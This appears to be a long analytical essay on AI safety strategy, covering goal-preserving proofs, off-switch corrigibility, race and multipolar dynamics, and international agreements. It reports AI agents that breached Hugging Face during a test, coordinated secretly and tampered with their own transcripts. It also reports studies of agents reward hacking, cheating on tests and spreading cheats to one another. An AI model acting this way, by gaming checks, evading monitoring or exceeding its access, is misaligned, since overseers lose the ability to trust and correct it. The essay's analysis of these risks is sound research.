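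Checks could provide some of that reliability. In the example of 10,000 rewrites, each has one chance in 10,000 of damaging the AI's goals. If a separate check caught 99 percent of the damaging rewrites before they took effect, only about one rewrite in a million would do undetected damage. Across all 10,000 rewrites, the goals would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving, without any proof. The check would have to be independent of the process that wrote the code, though, because otherwise it could miss the same mistakes.

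The other difficulty is that human review is slow. If people spent a day on each rewrite, reviewing 10,000 would take 27 years. Another AI could review them faster, but Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. They also warn that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. The case for proof is therefore strongest in a fast takeoff, which leaves people too little time to check anything afterwards.

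### Designs that accept correction

An AI that let people correct it would not need perfect goals at launch. In 2001 Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. He expected safeguards that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs to work for a while and then fail, so the AI would have to accept correction willingly. He thought a Friendly AI should be sensitive to what its programmers had intended, even when they had made a mistake. Ideally, it would redesign itself to follow a better theory of Friendliness if someone later worked one out.

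The computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues have shown how uncertainty could give an AI a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it first lets people decide, and they know which outcome the plan would have, they will block the plan if it is harmful, and the expected value rises to 8. Even if they judge wrongly a tenth of the time, the expected value is still 6.8.

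That reason to defer disappears once the AI becomes certain. If it is sure that the plan will do 10 units of good, it expects 10 from acting and only 9 from first asking people who wrongly block a tenth of good plans. A confident but mistaken AI would therefore have no reason to accept correction when people most needed it to. The designers would have to keep it uncertain about the right things or give it another reason to defer.

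If developers built an AI that accepted correction, they could be wrong about much of what people value and repair its goals later. This willingness to accept correction might be easier to specify and check than a full set of human values. But it would have to survive every rewrite, and its chance of surviving the same 10,000 rewrites would be 37 percent. People would also need to notice a problem while they could still act, so this approach depends on takeoff speed as well.

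### Launching now or waiting

A project with no rivals could take as long as it liked to reduce the risk. Now suppose that it has a rival. The project could launch its AI today with a chance p of catastrophe. If it waits, there is a chance s that the rival launches first, with a risk of q. Otherwise the project launches later with a lower risk, p′. If the first launch settles everything, launching now is safer than waiting when

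p < s·q + (1 − s)·p′.

With s = 0.5, q = 0.9 and p′ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.475. A careful project would do better to launch an AI with a 47 percent risk of catastrophe than to wait until the risk was 5 percent. If the risk of launching now was 40 percent, the project should wait only if the rival's chance of going first was below about 41 percent.

In a race this close, a perfect proof would reduce p′ from 5 percent to zero but lower the total risk of waiting only from 47.5 to 45 percent, because the rival would still launch first half the time. If the extra time needed for the proof raised the rival's chance of going first from 50 to 53 percent, the total risk would be higher than without the proof.

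The build-first plan is therefore hardest to carry out in a fast takeoff, the situation it was meant for. A proof is more valuable then because nobody can fix mistakes later, but a fast race leaves the least time to produce it. A large lead would help. If the rival had only a 5 percent chance of going first, waiting would carry a total risk of about 9 percent, and a perfect proof would cut that roughly in half. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might also speed up safety research, but the proof would be ready in time only if that research kept up with the rest of the field.

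The calculation also depends on q, which each project has to guess. For example, two equally careful projects might each have a 40 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if they launch now and a 5 percent risk if they wait. If each thinks the other's risk is 90 percent, both will want to launch, and the chance of catastrophe will be 40 percent. If each knew that the other's risk was 40 percent, the total risk of waiting would be 22.5 percent, and both would prefer to wait. If both did wait, the risk would fall to 5 percent. In this example, reliable information about the rival reduces the risk far more than a proof would.

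### Several projects at once

If several projects stay close in power, the first AI launched need not determine the outcome. When one AI goes wrong, people and other AIs may be able to notice the error, contain it and fix the design. Chan and colleagues think existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and outperform the rest, and that the spread of technology could help preserve those checks.

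Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepted part of this. He thought it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly if AI improved without sharp jumps and no single bad AI could cause a global catastrophe. But he considered sharp jumps likely, so he concentrated on the first AI. He also argued that wrongly expecting jumps was the safer mistake, because a strategy designed for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if one of them jumped ahead, whereas work on making the first AI Friendly would still be useful if none did. This is a good argument for doing the research early, but not for hurrying the launch.

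The safety gained from having several projects depends on whether their systems fail together. If five systems each have a 20 percent chance of being misaligned and their failures are independent, the chance that at least three are misaligned is 5.8 percent. That chance rises to 20 percent if either all five have the same flaw or none does. The table shows how the result changes with the number of misaligned systems needed to cause a disaster.

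| Misaligned systems needed for a disaster | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if failures are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% |

If a disaster requires at least three of five AI systems to be misaligned, independence between their failures provides much of the safety that proof was supposed to provide. A single dominant AI would need a failure rate of 5.8 percent to be as safe as five independent systems that each have a failure rate of 20 percent. Better engineering also reduces risk proportionally more when failures are independent. Halving each system's failure rate would cut the risk from 5.8 percent to about 0.9 percent, but only from 20 to 10 percent if failures were fully shared.

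But if one misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, five independent systems are much worse than one, because there are five chances for something to go wrong. Whether several projects are safer than a single winner therefore depends on how much damage one AI can do before the others stop it. Sotala's example of an AI that releases plagues belongs in the first row of the table.

### The Hugging Face incident

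In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Chan and colleagues say there were roughly 1,200 agents, which coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity.

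People and companies did correct the error. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an internal security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and told Hugging Face. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. OpenAI's customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced stolen credentials, tightened access to its servers and reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face also improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

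The defenders also had another option because there was more than one AI developer. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus model. A company facing a single dominant AI would have no rival model to try, though a rival model might not help.

But OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent left the first note on the improvised message board on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service that hosted the board, which erased the board, but agents had created a new one by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

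The alert came 68 days after the first note. If AI were improving ten times as fast as normal, almost two years' worth of progress would happen in that time. The agents were also only trying to get answers to a test. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's computers and form networks that are difficult to contain. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is evidence that people can recover from a serious failure by today's agents, but much weaker evidence that they could recover from one by an AI that plans for their response.

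### Do AI systems fail together?

The Hugging Face incident was one of several such failures. Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Developers use similar training methods, many of which reward a model for completing tasks, so it would not be surprising if their models developed similar bad habits.

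AI systems can also pick up bad behaviour from one another after release. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. They could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

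When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of members' work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 12 percent of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 percent where they stayed silent. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record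 showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

This kind of spread could be worse than a shared flaw. In the example of five systems, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is misaligned. If each of the others had a 94 percent chance of becoming misaligned too, the chance of at least three failures would also be about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a fully shared flaw. Even if the others followed only 34 percent of the time, the chance would be about 38 percent. These figures illustrate the possible effect of contagion, but they aren't forecasts, because copying a shortcut in a programming task is very different from adopting another AI's goals.

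Most of Vaid's experiments, including all the networks, also used copies of a single OpenAI model, so they are better evidence about one company's agents than about rival companies' systems. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a mixture of models might slow the spread of cheating. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models that resist may not always come from the same developer.

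Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often different models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

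Such different rates rule out fully shared failure on these tasks, because models that always failed together would have the same rate, but they don't show that failures are independent. Gray Swan gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0 percent. If its failures were independent of Claude Fable 5.2's, both models would cheat in about 0.3 percent of runs. If Gemini cheated in every run in which Claude did, both would cheat in 4.1 percent, which is Claude's overall rate. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the models' results scenario by scenario.

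The rates also vary within a single company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0 to at least 62.8 percent. Developers can evidently produce models that cheat much less, and OpenAI had the lowest rate only four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test doesn't show how much of OpenAI's low rate was due to the repairs it made, or whether a low rate of cheating makes a model's long-term goals any safer.

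### When slow change is irreversible

A slower takeoff with several projects gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but it also increases the risk of an irreversible one. Yudkowsky argued that if any one AI can cause a global catastrophe and people keep building new ones, one eventually will, just as someone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually turn over the ace of clubs. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 45 percent.

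Some dangers also spread faster than people can respond, even if AI itself improves gradually. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence can both move at the speed of software, so people would have a better chance of keeping up. A record of recovering from hacking incidents is therefore poor evidence that people could recover from an engineered plague.

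People could also lose control without any disaster. A reader of Sotala's post described a slow takeoff in which AIs become better than people at more and more jobs until they dominate the economy. Chan and colleagues add that automating important government functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Each step might be reversible at the time. But once AIs ran the power stations, hospitals and armed forces, switching them off could do so much harm that nobody would dare, even if their goals were plainly wrong. Proving that the first superintelligence had the right goals would not prevent this if the trouble came from thousands of ordinary systems installed over twenty years.

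However, the annual risk could fall over time. If it started at 2 percent and people learned enough from failures to cut it by a tenth each year, the total chance of an irreversible disaster would never exceed about 18 percent. A world with several projects can therefore do without a guarantee only if people keep learning from failures faster than new systems create new dangers.

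## Whether one system with correct goals is enough

Suppose a careful project builds an AI with the right goals and proves that they will survive every rewrite. If the sufficiency claim is true, people can then stop worrying about other projects, because this AI will protect everyone from them. To do that, the AI needs enough power to stop the AIs that other people build, as well as good goals.

### The first-mover effect

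In his 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy can survive a few defectors but needs the support of most people, or at least most AI researchers. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world, which can take decades.

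Which of these strategies could work depends on how much damage one AI can do. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest, it is enough for most researchers to be careful. A law that required researchers to report how they make their AIs Friendly, or penalised those whose AIs cause damage, wouldn't have to prevent every mistake. But if one bad AI could destroy humanity despite everything the good ones did, every researcher would have to be careful forever, which Yudkowsky thought was impossible.

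The build-first plan is a local strategy, and it relies on what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which humanity's future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence, such as being able to keep improving itself. He assumed that if the first AI to pass it had bad goals, it could wipe out humanity, and that if it had good goals, it could stop any hostile AI from doing so. His precedent was again humans and chimpanzees, since humans passed the threshold a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. If AI works the same way, people only need to get Friendly AI right "in one place and one time".

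An AI with correct goals that gained a decisive advantage could also solve other problems, such as arms races and dangerous new technologies. Yudkowsky hoped that Friendly AI would arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it should help people deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not make Friendly AI easier to build. He worried about nanotechnology because defences usually take more sophistication than weapons. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. An AI that was far enough ahead might develop defences against a new weapon before anyone had it.

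An AI that was merely harmless would not have these effects. Yudkowsky argued that AIs that choose never to improve beyond a fixed level make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat unrestricted AIs nor prevent people from building them.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model whether the first powerful AI can shut out the next one. It can if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. "Attack" here means anything that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. For example, if the attack takes 30 days, the rival is 15 days behind and its defence takes 3 days, the rival will be ready on day 18 and both AIs will survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins before the rival can start preparing a defence. The length of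 takeoff doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs.

A good AI may be slower to attack than a bad one because it must disable its rivals without hurting people. With the same 15-day lag and 3-day defence, an AI that could win recklessly in 12 days would run out of time if winning safely took 24. The verified AI therefore probably needs a larger lead than a careless one.

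### Using the advantage and keeping it

The AI also has to use its advantage for as long as the danger lasts. According to comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, MIRI changed its plan on this point in the mid-2010s. It had wanted to build a sovereign AI, which would act by itself on humanity's extrapolated wishes. It then turned to the idea of a "task AI", which would do one enormous job for its operators and leave the rest to people. One job people discussed was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

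Dai objected that this wouldn't work, because everyone would start building new GPUs the next day. Some other tasks, such as running copies of human minds on computers fast enough to keep up with AI, might have more lasting effects. But if the task is to stop dangerous AI, someone has to keep stopping it. The operators of a task AI would then hold power over everyone else for years, which is the situation a limited AI might seem to avoid.

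A single winner therefore has to gain a decisive advantage and use it, keep its goals through every self-modification, and have the goals that people actually wanted. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it gains the advantage, a 90 percent chance that it uses it well enough, a 99 percent chance that its goals survive and a 60 percent chance that they are the right goals. If these chances are independent, the plan has about a 43 percent chance of success. A perfect proof that the goals survive would add less than half a percentage point, while raising the chance that they are the right goals from 60 to 90 percent would add about 21 points.

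### The specification gap

A proof shows that a system has some precisely stated property. The specification gap is the difference between that property and what people wanted. For example, designers might prove that an AI will always try to minimise the number of people whom clinics record as ill. The AI could do this by closing all the clinics, and the proof would still be correct. The guarantee would make things worse, because the AI would resist anyone who tried to change its goal.

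The designers could improve the goal by counting people who are actually ill, but then they would have to define illness and decide how much freedom or money people should give up for better health. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are extremely complicated and that people can't see this complexity just by looking inward. Nobody has a complete list of what people value, so nobody can check a formal goal against one.

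Even a much simpler property can be hard to state correctly. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have published security proofs for certain widely used systems that others broke years later. The proofs had relied on mistaken assumptions, for instance about what an attacker could do. Those proofs were public, and researchers had good reasons to look for flaws. A small team working quickly and in secret would have fewer chances to find its mistakes. Another commenter replied that careful experts can still make systems that are probably quite secure, as long as they remember that their guarantees cover only certain kinds of attack. That is a fair defence of cryptography, but an AI's designers can't list in advance every way a superintelligence might satisfy a badly stated goal.

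In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a contest that shows how easily experts can misread a program. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to imagine two countries dismantling their nuclear weapons under inspection. The contestants had to write software that was supposed to recognise real warheads but secretly accepted fakes, and it had to look honest to expert judges. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A programming language designed for mathematical verification might have prevented the trick, but the inspectors could still have misunderstood what the program did.

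A proof could also make people too confident. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2006 chapter that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI isn't deadly in itself if you know you don't know, and that the danger comes from wrongly believing an AI will be Friendly. People with a correct proof of the wrong property might launch an AI they would otherwise have kept switched off.

### Letting the AI work out what people want

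Bostrom proposes that designers specify a way of finding the right values, instead of trying to write them down, and let the superintelligence find them, since it would be better at this than they are. He calls this indirect normativity, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known example. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared such a method to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting one's moral principles and judgments until they fit together.

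This approach should prevent some disasters. An AI that asked what people would want if they understood the situation would probably not close the clinics. The approach also means designers don't have to settle every moral question before launch.

But they have to decide whose wishes count, and Bostrom lists many doubtful cases, including people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. They also have to decide how to idealise those wishes and what to do when the results conflict. Assadi discusses whether moral views would converge after enough reflection. They might if there are objective moral facts that can be discovered by reasoning. Otherwise, different ways of idealising the same person's values could lead to different results, and so could applying the same method to different people.

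The designers' choice of method could then determine the future almost as much as a list of values would. They might be able to prove that the AI follows the method, but not that the method is the right one. Indirect normativity therefore replaces the problem of specifying human values with a problem that is probably easier, but some of the specification gap remains.

### The right to choose for everyone

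Even if the method works perfectly, a small group will have chosen it for everyone else. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the project's members get no special say in what the AI does afterwards. This answers the charge that they are taking over the world for themselves, but not the charge that they have risked everyone's lives without asking.

Dai asked what a "sane and moral process" for making this decision would look like, and whether anyone had written one down. He thought it implausible that a project relying on speed and secrecy could have one. He mentioned the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A secret project can't meet that standard, because the public can't support a project it doesn't know about.

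The two kinds of AI that MIRI considered also create different opportunities for abuse. An article quoted in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* explains that the makers of a sovereign AI could abuse their position mainly during development, because afterwards the AI acts without them. The operators of a task AI could abuse it for as long as they used it, so they need to be trustworthy for much longer, even though a task AI may be easier to specify.

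In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) address part of the fairness problem by proposing that everyone should get some share of the benefits of superintelligence, partly because everyone would be exposed to the risk. Sharing the benefits would make taking the risk fairer, but it wouldn't mean that everyone had agreed to it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan in the discussion of Dai's post. He had understood the argument for it to be that "every other possible plan is even worse", in which case critics have to compare it with a specific alternative, because listing its faults is not enough to refute it. Another commenter considered a more democratic international project, like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but thought it would still expose the world to terrible risks against most people's wishes, and that someone else would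 build the AI if the project waited for everyone to agree.

This defence depends on the assumption about speed. A careful project has no time to consult anyone if a rival will finish next month. But if takeoff lasts years and rivals stay close together, there is time for public debate, and the project can hardly claim that it had to act alone.

### Twenty developers

Now suppose that no project gains a decisive advantage, and that each of twenty developers has an independent 2 percent chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If one developer proves its AI perfectly safe, the risk from the other nineteen is still 1 − 0.98^19, or about 32 percent. The table compares this with some other changes.

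| Change | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 32% |
| Ten developers become perfectly safe | 18% |
| All twenty developers halve their risk | 18% |
| One becomes perfectly safe, and its AI prevents half of the catastrophes that others would cause | 17% |
| One becomes perfectly safe, and its AI prevents 90 percent of them | 4% |

The verified AI does a lot of good only if it can protect people from other AIs. A developer could provide some of this protection without ruling the world, for example by using its AI to repair software or detect new diseases. But if attackers needed to succeed only once, preventing 90 percent of catastrophes might take almost as much power as a singleton would have.

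Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more optimistic about a world with many AIs. In their example, each AI has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there is a large population of AIs, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may survive by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

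Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs people need as allies. With twenty independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88 percent, but the chance that most of them are is less than one in a million. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs. They still tentatively prefer many AIs to one, which is reasonable if an aligned minority can protect people, but not if any single AI can kill everyone.

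If one AI company refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can already download a different model. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were combining "cheap, capable open models", or access from illegal resellers, with hacking tools originally designed to test an organisation's defences.

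The agency added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities, so this is far from a global catastrophe. But it shows that one safe product doesn't make the others safe, and that a model whose goals are correct from its user's point of view can still do harm, since a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a criminal.

### When safety costs speed

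Safe developers can also lose ground to careless ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an AI arms race. How much ground a developer loses depends on whether safety takes a fixed amount of its resources or slows its growth.

Suppose two developers start out the same size. If safety permanently reduces one developer's output by 10 percent but both grow at the same rate, the safe developer keeps about 47 percent of their combined output. If safety instead slows its growth to 80 percent a year while its rival doubles every year, its share falls to 37 percent after five years and 26 percent after ten. Having to wait for a proof before every improvement would probably slow an AI's growth in this way, even if each proof took only a few days.

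Customers and staff may prefer a safe developer, though. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his company's strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company tries to show that responsible practices are possible and to make its competitors want to copy them, rather than to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

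This influence could do more good than one perfectly safe product. In the example with twenty developers, persuading all of them to halve their risk lowers the total risk about as much as making ten of them perfectly safe. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The pressure to copy good practices is also likely to be weakest when those practices are expensive.

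In November 2026, Anthropic tested how much a leading company can slow down by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

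The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days and says that this is probably a slight underestimate. That median is about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. Anthropic had not stopped its other research, which could continue to produce improvements while the training run was delayed.

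Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland predicts that doing this throughout takeoff would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A two-week wait can have more effect than a six-week training delay because it interrupts the feedback loop each time a better model appears.

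These results come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the training delay may have benefits that they don't measure, such as six weeks of security work that could prevent a theft. But the estimates suggest that one careful company can't give the world much more time by slowing down alone. If two weeks or even two months is not enough to finish a proof, the company needs its rivals to slow down too.

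### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could lead to a bad outcome even if every AI were guaranteed to do what its owner wanted. In his chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars took over most of their work. If people could copy digital workers as easily as software, wages could fall to the cost of running another copy, and anyone who depended on wages might not earn enough to live on. People who owned land or shares could do very well for as long as they kept them.

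Bostrom also worries about what would happen to the digital workers. Their owners would make more copies of whichever ones did the most work for the least money. If consciousness turned out not to help with work, competition might gradually produce a rich civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it, even if no owner ever wanted that.

Assadi calls the general case an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". He gives the historical example of early farmers, who were less healthy than hunter-gatherers but got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had decided that the whole world should farm.

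Assadi thinks the greater freedom from competitive pressure that modern societies seem to have may be temporary. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this puts them at a disadvantage. Technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate every uncompetitive practice. If progress eventually stopped, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere.

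One verified AI would not solve this problem. If it gave up some efficiency to protect its users' way of life, less scrupulous AIs could outgrow it, just as farmers outgrew hunter-gatherers. It could protect its users permanently if defence were much easier than attack, as when some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. But everyone else would still be at the mercy of their own AIs.

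A related danger is gradual disempowerment, a term from Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of their argument, competition and coordination failures could lead people to hand more and more power to AI until they no longer control their own societies. This could happen even if each AI did what an individual person intended. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a general who waited for human approval might lose the battle. Governments now need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but if AIs filled all of these roles, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

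Proofs about individual AIs don't cover this danger, because the harm comes from how people and AIs interact. Even if all twenty developers in the earlier example had perfectly safe AIs, people could still end up powerless. A singleton with good goals could prevent this, which is the best remaining argument for wanting one.

### Agreement in place of a winner

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future. If nothing else can, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least as high as the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50 percent chance, coordination a 50 percent chance if there is no world government, and defence a 50 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent,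 assuming people survive and stay in control long enough for competition to matter. Assadi's two routes to a world government are conquest and agreement, so the benefits of a singleton don't necessarily require a winner.

Binding standards are the most modest kind of agreement. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use new models to build better ones, with an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

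A standard doesn't have to be perfect if each developer is unlikely to cause a failure. In the example with twenty developers, if nineteen cut their yearly risk from 2 to 0.1 percent and one refused, the total risk would fall from 33 percent to about 4 percent. The developer that refused would account for about half of the remaining risk, so the standard would still need enforcement. National law can't bind foreign developers.

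Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. Under his proposal, the United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei also supports coordination with China on safety, but he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

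Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine whether countries could trust each other enough for such an agreement. People who favour racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

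Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out the risks of racing. Suppose each country that races adds a risk of catastrophe that takes 1.5 points from each country. A country then gets 3 points if both hold back and only 2.5 if it races alone, so it should hold back if it trusts the other to do so. If the other races, it gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by holding back, so it should race. An agreement can work here, but only if each country can check what the other is doing. If the loss were more than 2 points, each would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

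Assadi describes ways of making agreements more reliable. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, as Jon Hovi and collaborators have proposed for environmental agreements. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rival countries would build together to enforce a treaty. One side might hide a trick in the shared software, a risk illustrated by the Underhanded C Contest. A treaty bot would also need its own proof and would have its own specification gap.

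People have also protected shared resources without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered locations, drawing lots for them and moving one place along every day. They enforced the rules themselves. But it would be harder for an inspector to tell what software is running in a data centre than it is for a fisher to see a boat in the wrong place.

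Countries that can't agree may still deter one another by threatening sabotage, which doesn't require trust. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could help rogue groups hack computers or design viruses, and a threat to bomb data centres won't deter a group that runs a downloaded model on a few machines. States that rely on deterrence therefore also need some other way to keep dangerous models from these groups.

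A singleton could also form later, after several AI projects had grown powerful together. In his chapter on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom suggests that the surviving powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and wasteful competition, and that advanced technology could make it easier to check that everyone was keeping their promises. Many people expect AIs to be especially good at such checks because they could show each other their code. Assadi is less sure, since the code of a system like today's neural networks might be as hard for an AI to understand as our brains are for us.

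Such a union could grow out of existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons, but it can't force anyone to obey. Assadi says that if global bodies could enforce their decisions, they would be a world government. Such a government would have a better claim to legitimacy than a secret project, because many governments would have agreed to it, but it would be just as hard to remove if it went wrong.

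The RAND Corporation has compared these options for the United States. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND says that trying to dominate makes sense only if a country can gain and keep a decisive advantage. Cooperation can work only if countries can restrain AI development, and deterrence only if they can suppress each other's projects. RAND doesn't think anyone knows enough to choose yet. It recommends spending now on AI safety, on ways to verify agreements and on preparing society for disruption, so that several strategies remain possible.

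MIRI has moved further from its original plan, which was meant to make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary. According to a comment in the discussion of Dai's post, it is now working towards an international ban on advanced AI, which would require that cooperation but might give people time to become more intelligent themselves before they try again.

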